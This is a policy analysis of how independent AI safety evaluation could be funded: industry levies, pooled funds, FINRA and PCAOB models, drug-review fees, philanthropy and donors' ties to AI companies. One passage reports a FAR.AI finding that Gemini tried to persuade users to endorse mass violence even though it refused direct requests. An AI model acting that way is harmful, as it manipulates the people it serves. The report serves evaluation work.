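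Koivula and Tlaie are unusual in proposing a specific rate. In July 2025 they suggested that the leading companies create an AI Assessment Fund and each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, those companies' capital expenditures ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compared this to the average fee S&P 500 companies pay for a financial audit.

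The fund, not the contributing companies, would select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. This arrangement is also meant to avoid antitrust problems, which can arise when competitors pool money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, would bring the founding companies together and provide the first money, and philanthropists could add to the fund.

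Investment has grown a great deal since then. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, according to Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. At the proposed rate that gives

0.0005 × $725 billion ≈ $363 million a year

or about $91 million per company, nearly twice the top of the original range. For these four companies it is an upper bound, because some of the money goes to warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and AI that isn't general-purpose. If half of it counted, they would pay about $181 million.

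The calculation leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing power. Adding their rental payments would partly count the same equipment twice, since the owners' capital spending already includes it. Leaving the payments out means that Microsoft or Amazon pays to evaluate another company's model. A workable rule would have to specify whether rental payments count, and the companies concerned would care a lot about that choice.

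Even the lower figure, $363 million, is about 27 times the contributions METR received in 2024. At AVERI's cost of roughly $460,000 per person per year, it would pay for nearly 790 people, before any extra computing costs. METR already struggles to hire, so the field couldn't absorb that much money soon. A fund could start at a tenth of the proposed rate, collect $36 million a year, and still pay for more evaluation than any single nonprofit does today. For the first few years, ensuring that the companies keep paying matters more than the exact rate.

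Koivula and Tlaie like capital spending as a base because the fund would grow automatically with AI development. The fund would also shrink when that spending fell, so at a fixed rate it would need to save in good years to keep its evaluators in bad ones.

### The AI Safety Fund, 2023 to 2025

AI developers have already tried a small voluntary pool. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founders of the Frontier Model Forum, created the AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million. Part of that money came from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

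The money was for independent researchers, mainly to develop new evaluations and better "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The four companies had promised the White House earlier that year to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities, and the Forum presented the fund as part of keeping that promise. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, administered the fund with advice from a committee of independent experts, grantmakers and experts from AI companies. The contributors therefore had some influence over the fund but did not run it.

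The fund opened its first round of grants in April 2024 and has distributed two rounds. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing down, and the Forum took over management of the fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to narrowly scoped research projects on urgent problems. The Forum announced new grantees in December 2025. Its summary of the fund doesn't give the remaining balance or the amount each contributor paid.

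The fund was smaller than METR's contributions for 2024 alone, and it mostly paid for research into methods, which is useful but doesn't check a particular developer's claims. It also had no formula that would have produced a second payment. The loss of Meridian is more worrying for anyone planning a larger fund, because the separation between the companies and the money depended on that one contractor. When it closed, the companies' own association took its place. This could have happened without anyone intending it. Koivula and Tlaie, writing the month after Meridian's announcement, still cited its role as a precedent for their own fund. A new fund would do well to decide in advance who would replace its administrator, and not to let the contributors choose.

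### Why a company might not pay

In July 2026 xAI was the only major developer outside the Forum, according to TechCentral. The Forum does not name xAI or Meta as contributors, but both can use whatever methods the grantees publish. Economists call this free riding, and it can stop a voluntary fund even when every company would be better off with one.

Suppose six developers are each asked for $20 million. Every dollar in the fund is worth 40 cents to each developer, whether or not that developer paid, because good evaluations prevent accidents that would damage the whole industry. Each dollar therefore produces $2.40 of benefit in total.

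| Companies that pay | Size of fund | Net gain for each payer | Net gain for each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $120 million | $28 million | – |
| 5 | $100 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| 3 | $60 million | $4 million | $24 million |
| 2 | $40 million | −$4 million | $16 million |
| 0 | $0 | – | $0 |

Whatever the others do, a company that pays $20 million gets back only $8 million of benefit from its own contribution, so it is $12 million better off not paying. If all six companies reason this way, there is no fund, and each misses out on the $28 million it would have gained if everyone had paid.

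One solution is a conditional pledge, under which nobody owes anything until all six have signed. A company that refuses then loses the $28 million, so signing becomes the better choice. But any one of the six can block the fund, and the problem returns when the pledges expire. A fund could also offer payers a benefit that non-payers can't have, such as the right to advertise an independent evaluation, as long as the benefit is worth more than $12 million to them. A levy with a penalty above $12 million would work without anyone's agreement.

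The example oversimplifies why companies would refuse to pay. For companies that invest $180 billion a year, $20 million is trivial, so saving it can't be the main reason. They have more to lose from a delayed launch or an embarrassing report. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been willing to bear some costs of evaluation in 2026, but only when they chose the evaluators and the work was on their own models. A pooled fund is more credible because the companies paying into it don't have that control, but this also means they have less to gain from contributing.

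### An opt-in fee

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors. An industry fee would finance the auditors, and each developer could choose whether to pay it. The clearinghouse would assign the auditors, so a developer that paid could not choose its own. Some of the money would help new auditing firms get started.

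Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the paper, prefer accredited private auditors partly because they expect federal agencies to become less independent. They cite the Supreme Court's decisions in *Loper Bright*, which ended the rule that courts should defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. Events at the government's AI testing centre in 2026 suggest that they are right to worry. However, the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body, so a White House that could silence the testing centre might be able to pressure the clearinghouse too.

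An opt-in fee is easier to get through Congress than a tax, but it leaves the free-rider problem mostly unsolved. A developer that expects a bad audit can stay out and keep hiring its own evaluator. The plan therefore needs to make a clearinghouse audit valuable to developers. For example, if the Illinois audit law accepted only auditors assigned by the clearinghouse, developers would have to opt in, and the fee would in effect be mandatory.

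### A FINRA for AI

The proposal with the most support from developers came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he called for a US standards body to test the most capable models. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms pay for FINRA, partly through charges on their revenue and trading, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets, supervises it.

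Hassabis wrote that the money "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because the body would have to hire first-rate researchers and pay for large-scale testing, but he gave no formula for contributions. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, every model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, whatever its country of origin. This requirement would largely end free riding if the body refused to test models from developers that hadn't paid.

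The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded warmly. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, did too, although he has generally opposed technology regulation. Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop and which would have the SEC oversee the new body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stricter, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release from the first day.

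Critics questioned whether FINRA was worth copying, and Kahn collected several complaints about it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of serving the firms that fund it. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. FINRA can also label high-risk firms "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year it had this power. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that litigate over securities, and its count rests on its own reading of public records, but its complaint is more concrete than the others.

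Brokerage firms can't opt out of FINRA, so these complaints are not about free riding. A pooled fund stops any single company from punishing an evaluator, but it still depends on the industry, whose members may all want lenient rules. FINRA tries to prevent such leniency by having more public members than industry members on its board. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that this protection can weaken over time as public members acquire their own conflicts of interest.

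Nguyen and colleagues recommend dividing the work by who may pay for it. AI companies should not fund the writing of standards that define a safe model, but they could pay for shared testing equipment that every evaluator would use. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues also want each developer to sign a single agreement covering both several years of funding and access to its models, including those it only uses internally, so that it can't quietly withdraw either one. This addresses a weakness of nearly every other pooled fund, where a developer can pay in full and then refuse to give the evaluator access.

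The voluntary first stage also drew criticism. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI research, accepted the practical case for it but said the plan needed a clear timetable for making the tests mandatory. According to TechCentral, former Federal Communications Commission chairman Tom Wheeler has noted that international financial standards worked because there were real penalties for ignoring them. During a voluntary stage, a developer that skips the 30-day review can launch a month before a rival that submits to it.

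Hassabis had hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026. In late November, federal safeguards were still mostly voluntary, and several bills that would require independent audits had not become law, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

### The fee behind American audit oversight

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has been funded mainly by a compulsory levy for two decades. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect and discipline the firms that audit public companies. Congress requires listed companies and brokers above a certain size to pay the levy, called the "accounting support fee".

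The PCAOB uses the fixed-budget method. Each year it draws up a budget, and the SEC approves both the budget and the fee. By law the fee may not exceed the board's recoverable expenses (Federal Register, 2012), so the board can't build up an endowment from it. According to the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an ordinary company pays if its average market value over the previous year was more than $75 million, and its share of the total is its market value divided by the combined market value of all payers. Investment funds pay only above $500 million, and the formula counts a tenth of their value.

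The SEC set the PCAOB's accounting support fee at $306.0 million for 2026, with public companies owing $280.3 million and brokers $25.7 million, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). A company that made up 2% of the total market value would owe about $5.6 million. Market value works less well for setting AI developers' fees, because Google's share price mostly reflects its other businesses and a private developer has no share price.

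Companies find it very hard to avoid paying. Late payments accrue interest at 6% a year, and non-payment is illegal. More importantly, a listed company needs a clean audit opinion on its accounts, and an auditor cannot sign one while the company has an overdue fee, apart from a one-time exception and a few minor ones. A company can dispute its category or the arithmetic, but not how the board uses the money. An AI levy could be enforced in a similar way, by making proof of payment a condition for releasing a model.

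The fee has given the board a lot of independence from the companies that pay it, partly because there are so many of them. In the early years the board sent notices to more than 8,500 companies. The largest 1,000 owed 87% of the total, and nearly two-thirds of the companies owed $1,000 or less, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*. An AI levy would have perhaps half a dozen large payers. If one of them went bankrupt or challenged the levy in court, the fund could lose a sixth or more of its income.

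The board is much less independent of the SEC, which also appoints its members. In December 2025, after pressure from the SEC, the board cut its 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). It also cut its chair's salary by 52% and planned to reduce its staff from 864 to 817. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the fee "functions as a tax" and that the board had to spend it responsibly. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other members. Logothetis had spent forty years at EY, one of the biggest firms the board inspects (Newsfile, 2026, *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB*). In August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

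None of this proves that the board has become lenient. The board approved its cuts unanimously, and someone with forty years in auditing knows where to look for problems. Enforcement against auditors fell in 2025 (Law360, *SEC, PCAOB Auditor Enforcement Plummeted In 2025*), but the board's budget rose 3.9% that year, so a lack of money doesn't explain the fall. The board has now approved $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). If the SEC also approves it, the budget will be about 12% below the 2025 budget.

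The PCAOB is also a limited model for an AI fund, because its fee pays for the body that checks auditors, while companies still choose and pay the auditors themselves. An AI levy modelled closely on it would pay for inspectors of evaluators, and developers would still pay the evaluators directly. The board's 2026 budget happens to be almost exactly what Koivula and Tlaie's rate would raise from the four big spenders, so an AI levy could in principle pay for oversight on that scale.

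### Drug-review fees

Drug review fees are closer to what an AI fund would do, because they pay for the evaluation itself. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States pays the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review it. In the 2026 fiscal year, an application with clinical data cost about $4.7 million. The company pays when it applies, has no say in who reviews the drug, and gets no refund if the FDA rejects it. Small businesses can get a waiver for their first application.

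The FDA also charges a yearly fee for approved products. It aims to collect about 80% of its fee revenue this way and 20% from applications, so a slow year for new drugs doesn't leave the agency short of reviewers. An AI fund could likewise combine a charge per model with a larger annual charge. The act also lets the FDA collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own funding for drug review above a minimum, so that legislators can't entirely replace public money with industry money.

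The FDA's drug reviews became much faster after 1992, when fees from drug companies allowed it to hire more staff. Fees now cover roughly two-thirds of its spending on human drugs. No company can punish the agency for rejecting its drug, so the FDA is independent of individual payers. But the law authorizing the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over the fees and how fast it will work. Critics say this makes the agency treat drug companies as its customers. For the first ten years, the FDA couldn't spend the fees on monitoring the safety of drugs already on the market.

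The deadlines may have made drug approvals less safe. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs the FDA had approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. FDA staff disputed the data and the conclusion. If the effect is real, it came from deadlines the industry had negotiated in return for its fees, without any company influencing the review of its own drug. AI developers would probably ask for deadlines too, since a month's delay can matter more to them than the fee.

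The FDA's authority to charge drug fees will expire at the end of September 2027 unless Congress renews the current law.

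## Philanthropic money and donors' ties to AI companies

Donors can pay for evaluation before any rule requires it, because they need neither the law that a levy on developers would require nor the developers' consent that a voluntary pool would. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has funded work on AI safety since 2015. Its chair, Cari Tuna, said in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that a donor can pay for work that may well fail, while governments have to justify their decisions to voters and companies to shareholders.

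In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited researchers to apply for grants to build harder tests for AI agents. According to its *Request for Proposals*, a later call that closed in April 2025, British and American government testers used two benchmarks funded by those grants, LAB-Bench for biology research and Cybench for hacking, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

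Donors can also pay for tests that no client would order. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when someone asked for the same thing directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and reduced Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This account comes from *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. Founders Pledge funds FAR.AI, so it has a reason to present the work as a success. Founders Pledge also says that Google is the only major developer whose published safety framework tracks manipulation, so the others had little reason to commission such a test.

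### What each kind of grant leaves to the donor

A project grant pays for a specific piece of work. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge gave Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month task force to test models for manipulation before the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It also gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard of evaluation results. The donor chooses the question and can choose a different one when the money runs out. Project grants work well when there is a deadline, but an evaluator that notices a worse problem halfway through can't simply switch to it.

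General support lets the evaluator choose its own questions, but the donor still decides whether to renew, so the length of the grant matters a lot. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces the text of a $28.7 million grant that Coefficient recommended for FAR.AI in September 2025. The grant averages about $9.6 million a year over three years, and FAR.AI shouldn't need a renewal before 2028.

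With a matching gift, the donor adds a fixed amount for every dollar others give. If a donor offers to match up to $5 million one for one and the evaluator raises $3 million elsewhere, the donor owes $3 million. The donor sets the ratio and limit in advance, and the other givers then determine the sum. The terms also have to specify whose gifts count, since a one-for-one match that included gifts from developers' employees would double the effect of their money.

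A capital gift to an endowment leaves the donor with the least discretion. Once the money belongs to the endowment, the donor can't withhold next year's income unless the gift agreement includes a board seat or a right to take the capital back. It is also the most expensive kind of gift. A donor who gives an evaluator $6 million a year would have to give an endowment $150 million to replace that income at a 4% payout rate.

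The biggest donor in the field could afford a $150 million endowment but may not want to fund one. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, are trying to "move faster to spend down our resources". Donors who think the next few years of AI development will matter most may question keeping $144 million of their gift invested during the first year. They might prefer to give the same sum to a fund that spends $30 million a year for five years. Such a fund would still remove the donors' yearly decision about whether to renew their support.

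### Who pays the evaluators

Coefficient gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) says Coefficient directed more than $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, which include global health and farm animal welfare. A recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, forecast around $1 billion in 2026 for AI alone. Two years earlier, Coefficient had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field, according to its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. That is steep growth, although the two AI figures may not cover the same kinds of grant, and only part of each pays for evaluation.

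Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in alongside METR after the Hugging Face attack, is a large recipient of philanthropic money. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that this kind of safety infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

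Redwood's income has been extremely uneven. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article that cites the group's tax filings, puts its revenue at $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. These figures call for some caution, because the article also says Coefficient has given away only about $336 million across all causes since 2011, which is far too low. The drop in revenue may also be partly an accounting effect, since American charities often record a multi-year grant in full in the year the donor promises it. Even so, an organisation that depends on a few very large grants has to plan for when they end.

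Epoch AI, a nonprofit that runs benchmarks and studies trends in AI, publishes the most useful funding record of these groups. In *Funders*, it lists every gift of $70,000 or more, nearly all with dates and amounts. Coefficient gave $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in stated amounts since June 2022. The latest gift, $22.7 million in October 2026, is almost half the total. Epoch also earns money from contracts, including some with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but doesn't publish the amounts.

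Jaan Tallinn, who had also given to the AI Safety Fund, gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025, according to Epoch's list. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs, gave Epoch another $646,000 in two grants in 2026. The fund also recommends grants to METR.

METR's donors are more varied. Its first large gift came through a collaborative fund housed at TED, the conference organisation (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). METR now also names the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street, the British government's AI Security Institute and several pooled funds. It doesn't name Coefficient. Unlike Epoch's list, METR's gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much METR relies on any one donor.

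Coefficient Giving thinks the field depends too heavily on its money, which is consistent with the ICML mapping study's findings on concentrated funding. In October 2025 it published *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, a public appeal for other donors to fund the field too.

### Shares, marriages and former jobs

The best-known personal ties are those of Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and joined the company in January 2025, as it confirmed to Fortune (2025). Karnofsky has disclosed that his wife holds significant equity in Anthropic and has held equity in OpenAI. Berger has run Coefficient since 2023, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient's grants.

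Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, has a conflict-of-interest policy for its staff. According to a summary published under the old name, staff who investigate grants must list close friends, relatives, former employers and financial interests that might overlap with their work, and update the list at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers can then require a staff member to disclose a conflict to whoever approves the grant or to withdraw from the case, or they can require an independent reviewer. Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list. The summary has no rule about shares owned by the donors whose money Coefficient gives away. In 2017 the organization also generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships alongside its grants, so outsiders can't check how it applies the policy.

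Some donors have owned shares in AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and observes its board meetings. The Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation together bought $7.5 million of the Anthropic shares that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold for $884 million in 2024, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. Epoch discloses that it invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks.

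Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that some of the billionaires have transferred their stakes to charitable vehicles, and links to a Forbes profile of a couple giving away a $20 billion Facebook fortune, evidently Moskovitz and Tuna. Tallinn's $600,000 gift to Epoch came from a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity whose donor has given up ownership of the money but can still recommend grants. The charity therefore owned the money before Epoch received it, but this doesn't show who owns Tallinn's Anthropic shares.

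Transferring shares to charity removes only part of a donor's tie to an AI company. Moskovitz can't become personally richer from shares he has given away, but the charity that holds them will have more to give if Anthropic does well. His fortune also comes from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is an AI developer that METR has assessed, so any Meta shares that he or Good Ventures still hold would be another tie.

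The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case of a donor with ties to an AI company. It controls OpenAI and owned about 26% of it after the company's restructuring in 2025, a stake then worth around $130 billion. If the foundation paid evaluators, they would be taking money from a part-owner of OpenAI, even though that owner is a charity.

### Gifts that wait for a share sale

Much more philanthropic money may be coming. As of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to go public before the end of the year. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the two listings would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away 10% of that each year, they would give roughly $40 billion annually, which Berger compared to four or five Gates Foundations. Smith expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the main channels for this money. Berger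 said that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, the pledges were worth about $38 billion in total, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Until the founders sell or transfer their shares, the value of the pledges rises and falls with Anthropic's. A 1% fall would reduce them by $378 million, more than five times the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August. This gives donors a financial reason, and even a charitable one, to dislike a report that might frighten investors. Transformer, a news site about AI, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, so some of the journalism about donors' ties to AI companies also depends on Coefficient.

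Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. That worry is fair for the new money but applies less to the grants that built Redwood and Epoch, because Good Ventures was giving away money made from Facebook long before Anthropic had any valuation. Some Anthropic money doesn't depend on an IPO either, since in February the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares.

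FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, promised large grants for AI safety, and nonprofits that had counted on them were left without the money when the exchange collapsed in 2022. Jeff Kaufman, a director at SecureBio, pointed out that Anthropic employees earned their shares legitimately, so nobody could reclaim their gifts as happened with FTX's. But that protects only gifts they have already made, and an evaluator that hired 20 people because of a pledge could still be unable to pay them if the donor did not pay.

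Anthropic's own rules complicate gifts from its employees to safety evaluators. Its safety policy of February 2026 requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, said that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Transformer found that FAR.AI and two other AI safety nonprofits had no published policy on donations from developers' employees. In METR's fundraising appeal, Barnes accepted such donations within limits, but METR's website now rules out any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company.

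### Bak-Coleman's objection

On 28 November 2026, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman published an essay responding to the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He looked at who funds and staffs the forum's twelve member organisations, relationships he is also mapping for a separate project. He found that all but a few belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI.

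He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which then set up organisations that call themselves independent evaluators. He asks whether putting a tax-exempt nonprofit between a company and its evaluator is enough to remove any real influence.

He also discusses the staff's professional ties. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, has worked as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and as AI programme director at Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker that supports METR. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. People who have worked together for years and expect to do so again may go easy on each other, whoever funds them.

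Bak-Coleman's main concern is public trust. In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR asks staff to imagine publishing every conflict in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies that test to the whole field with an invented example. If the companies were BP and Shell, the charity "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluator "Cleaner Futures", few people would consider the evaluator independent.

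The oil comparison is somewhat unfair, because Carboniferous Giving sounds like a charity that an oil company pays for, and the AI developers don't fund Coefficient. A closer parallel would be a charity whose founder made his fortune elsewhere and also bought oil shares. Bak-Coleman also gives no example of a donor who changed a finding. His map of the connections shows that links exist but not how strong they are, and he says he used AI extensively to build it and asks readers to report errors. But his argument is that the public has little reason to trust an arrangement like this one, not that anyone has cheated, so proof that everybody involved is honest wouldn't fully answer it.

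### What the replies answer

Evaluators and donors set out most of their defence in policies and interviews before Bak-Coleman wrote. The easiest part is disclosure. Epoch's dated list lets anyone calculate how heavily Epoch depends on Coefficient, and METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove. Bak-Coleman built much of his case from pages like these. Disclosure addresses the suspicion that someone is hiding something, and it lets readers give a report less weight. But it doesn't make the evaluator less dependent, and it rarely covers the donors' own shares.

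Evaluators can also deny donors any say over their findings. When Epoch AI takes on work with a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. The newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* offers some evidence that donors' investments don't necessarily soften the results. SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices, gets most of its money from Tallinn, yet it has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. This evidence is not conclusive, because Anthropic still came first among the companies SaferAI rated and an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its ratings.

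Editorial independence also protects evaluators only once they exist, so it doesn't limit the donor's greatest power, which is to decide who becomes one. Coefficient now devotes more of its effort to finding founders for organisations it thinks are missing, including specialised third-party auditors. Even though it can't dictate what a new auditor will find, it can choose founders whose views it shares. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. A funder could have many other reasons to turn down a protest group, and outsiders can't tell which one applied.

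Berger answers that there was hardly any other money. Governments had been slow, and their AI institutes struggled to keep staff. As for companies, he told Smith, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." He is right about the past decade, when there would have been almost no nonprofit evaluators without donors. But a lack of alternatives doesn't make evaluators independent of that money. His defence will also get weaker if pooled contributions or levies from developers become available, because evaluators could then refuse donors' money.

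The most promising reply is that an evaluator can have several donors, so that no single donor can close it down. METR comes closest to this. Several donors help much less if they all take the same advice. In 2025 Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, and for an evaluator all of it came through one set of staff. A long list of donors also doesn't answer Bak-Coleman's complaint about shared careers and beliefs if the donors all come from the same circle. METR's list includes the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, which are outside that circle, but also Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which are in it.

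### When the largest donor leaves

Two hypothetical evaluators illustrate how much a second or third donor helps. Each has a budget of $10 million a year and $5 million in reserve. The first gets $6 million from its main donor and $2 million from each of two others. The second gets $2 million from each of five donors. The table shows what happens when each loses its largest donor, assuming that a staff member costs about $460,000 a year, as at AVERI.

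| | Main donor gives 60% | Largest donor gives 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Income lost per year | $6 million | $2 million |
| Time until the reserve is gone, with spending unchanged | 10 months | 30 months |
| Staff it can pay without the reserve, out of about 22 | 9 | 17 |
| Increase needed from the remaining donors | 150% | 25% |

If the donor who provides 60% of the first evaluator's funding left, the evaluator would have ten months to find $6 million a year or dismiss more than half its staff. Its director will know this long before the donor hints at anything, and will hesitate to publish a report the donor might hate. The other evaluator's director can afford to lose a donor over a report.

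Suppose that each donor has a 10% chance of leaving in any given year, independently of the others. The evaluator with five donors then loses at least one in 41% of years, compared with 27% for the evaluator with three. But it loses 60% or more of its income in fewer than 1% of years, compared with 10% for the other. That advantage depends on the donors leaving for separate reasons. If all five had planned to give from Anthropic shares, a crash in the share price could end all their donations at once, and the evaluator would be nearly as exposed as if it had only one donor.

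A funder can limit its own share. Coefficient and Good Ventures cap their support for GiveWell's operations at 20% of its operating expenses, according to GiveWell (2017), although Tuna also sits on GiveWell's board. Under such a cap, the donor can give at most $1 for every $4 from elsewhere. That suits GiveWell, which has many other donors, but the other gifts on Epoch's list total only $2.2 million, so a 20% cap on gifts would have held Coefficient to about $550,000 instead of $47.8 million. A new evaluator would do better with a cap that started at 60% and fell to 20% over about five years, giving it time to find other donors.

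## Money from impact investors and insurers

Unlike donors, investors expect their money back, usually with a profit, so an evaluator that takes investment has to sell something. Impact investors, who also want a social result, may accept a low return or just their capital back, but the evaluator still needs revenue to repay them. If that revenue comes from the developers whose models it tests, the investment creates the same problems as the direct fee.

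Vals AI's industry benchmarks help companies choose a model. Goodfire's work for OpenAI is partly meant for OpenAI's own researchers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the insurance startup that donated to AVERI, deals with companies that sell AI agents to other businesses. Those companies want a certificate and an insurance policy to show their buyers. None of these customers is paying mainly to find out whether a developer's safety claims are true.

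### Shares in a for-profit evaluator

An investor who buys shares from a company gets nothing back until the company pays dividends or someone else buys the shares. If the company fails, the investor usually loses the whole investment and has no right to be repaid. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, which have no shares to sell, so they could not raise money this way.

AIUC raised $15 million in 2025 at a valuation of $57.43 million including the new money, according to Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*. The investors got about 26% of the company. Venture investors often hope to make ten times their money, which would require AIUC to be worth at least $574 million. If a buyer would pay five times its annual revenue, AIUC would need about $115 million of revenue a year to reach that value, more than eight times what METR received in contributions in 2024. *AIUC $40m*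 (Neely, 2026) cites a podcast for the claim that AIUC has now raised $40 million, but does not make clear whether this includes the first $15 million.

Shareholders can also have ties to developers. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) lists Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among AIUC's investors. Nat Friedman, whose firm led the funding round, joined Meta's AI laboratory soon afterwards. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early Anthropic employee, and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani was METR's chief operating officer. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions rule out an evaluator that a developer owns, but it is less clear how they apply to one in which a developer's co-founder has a personal stake.

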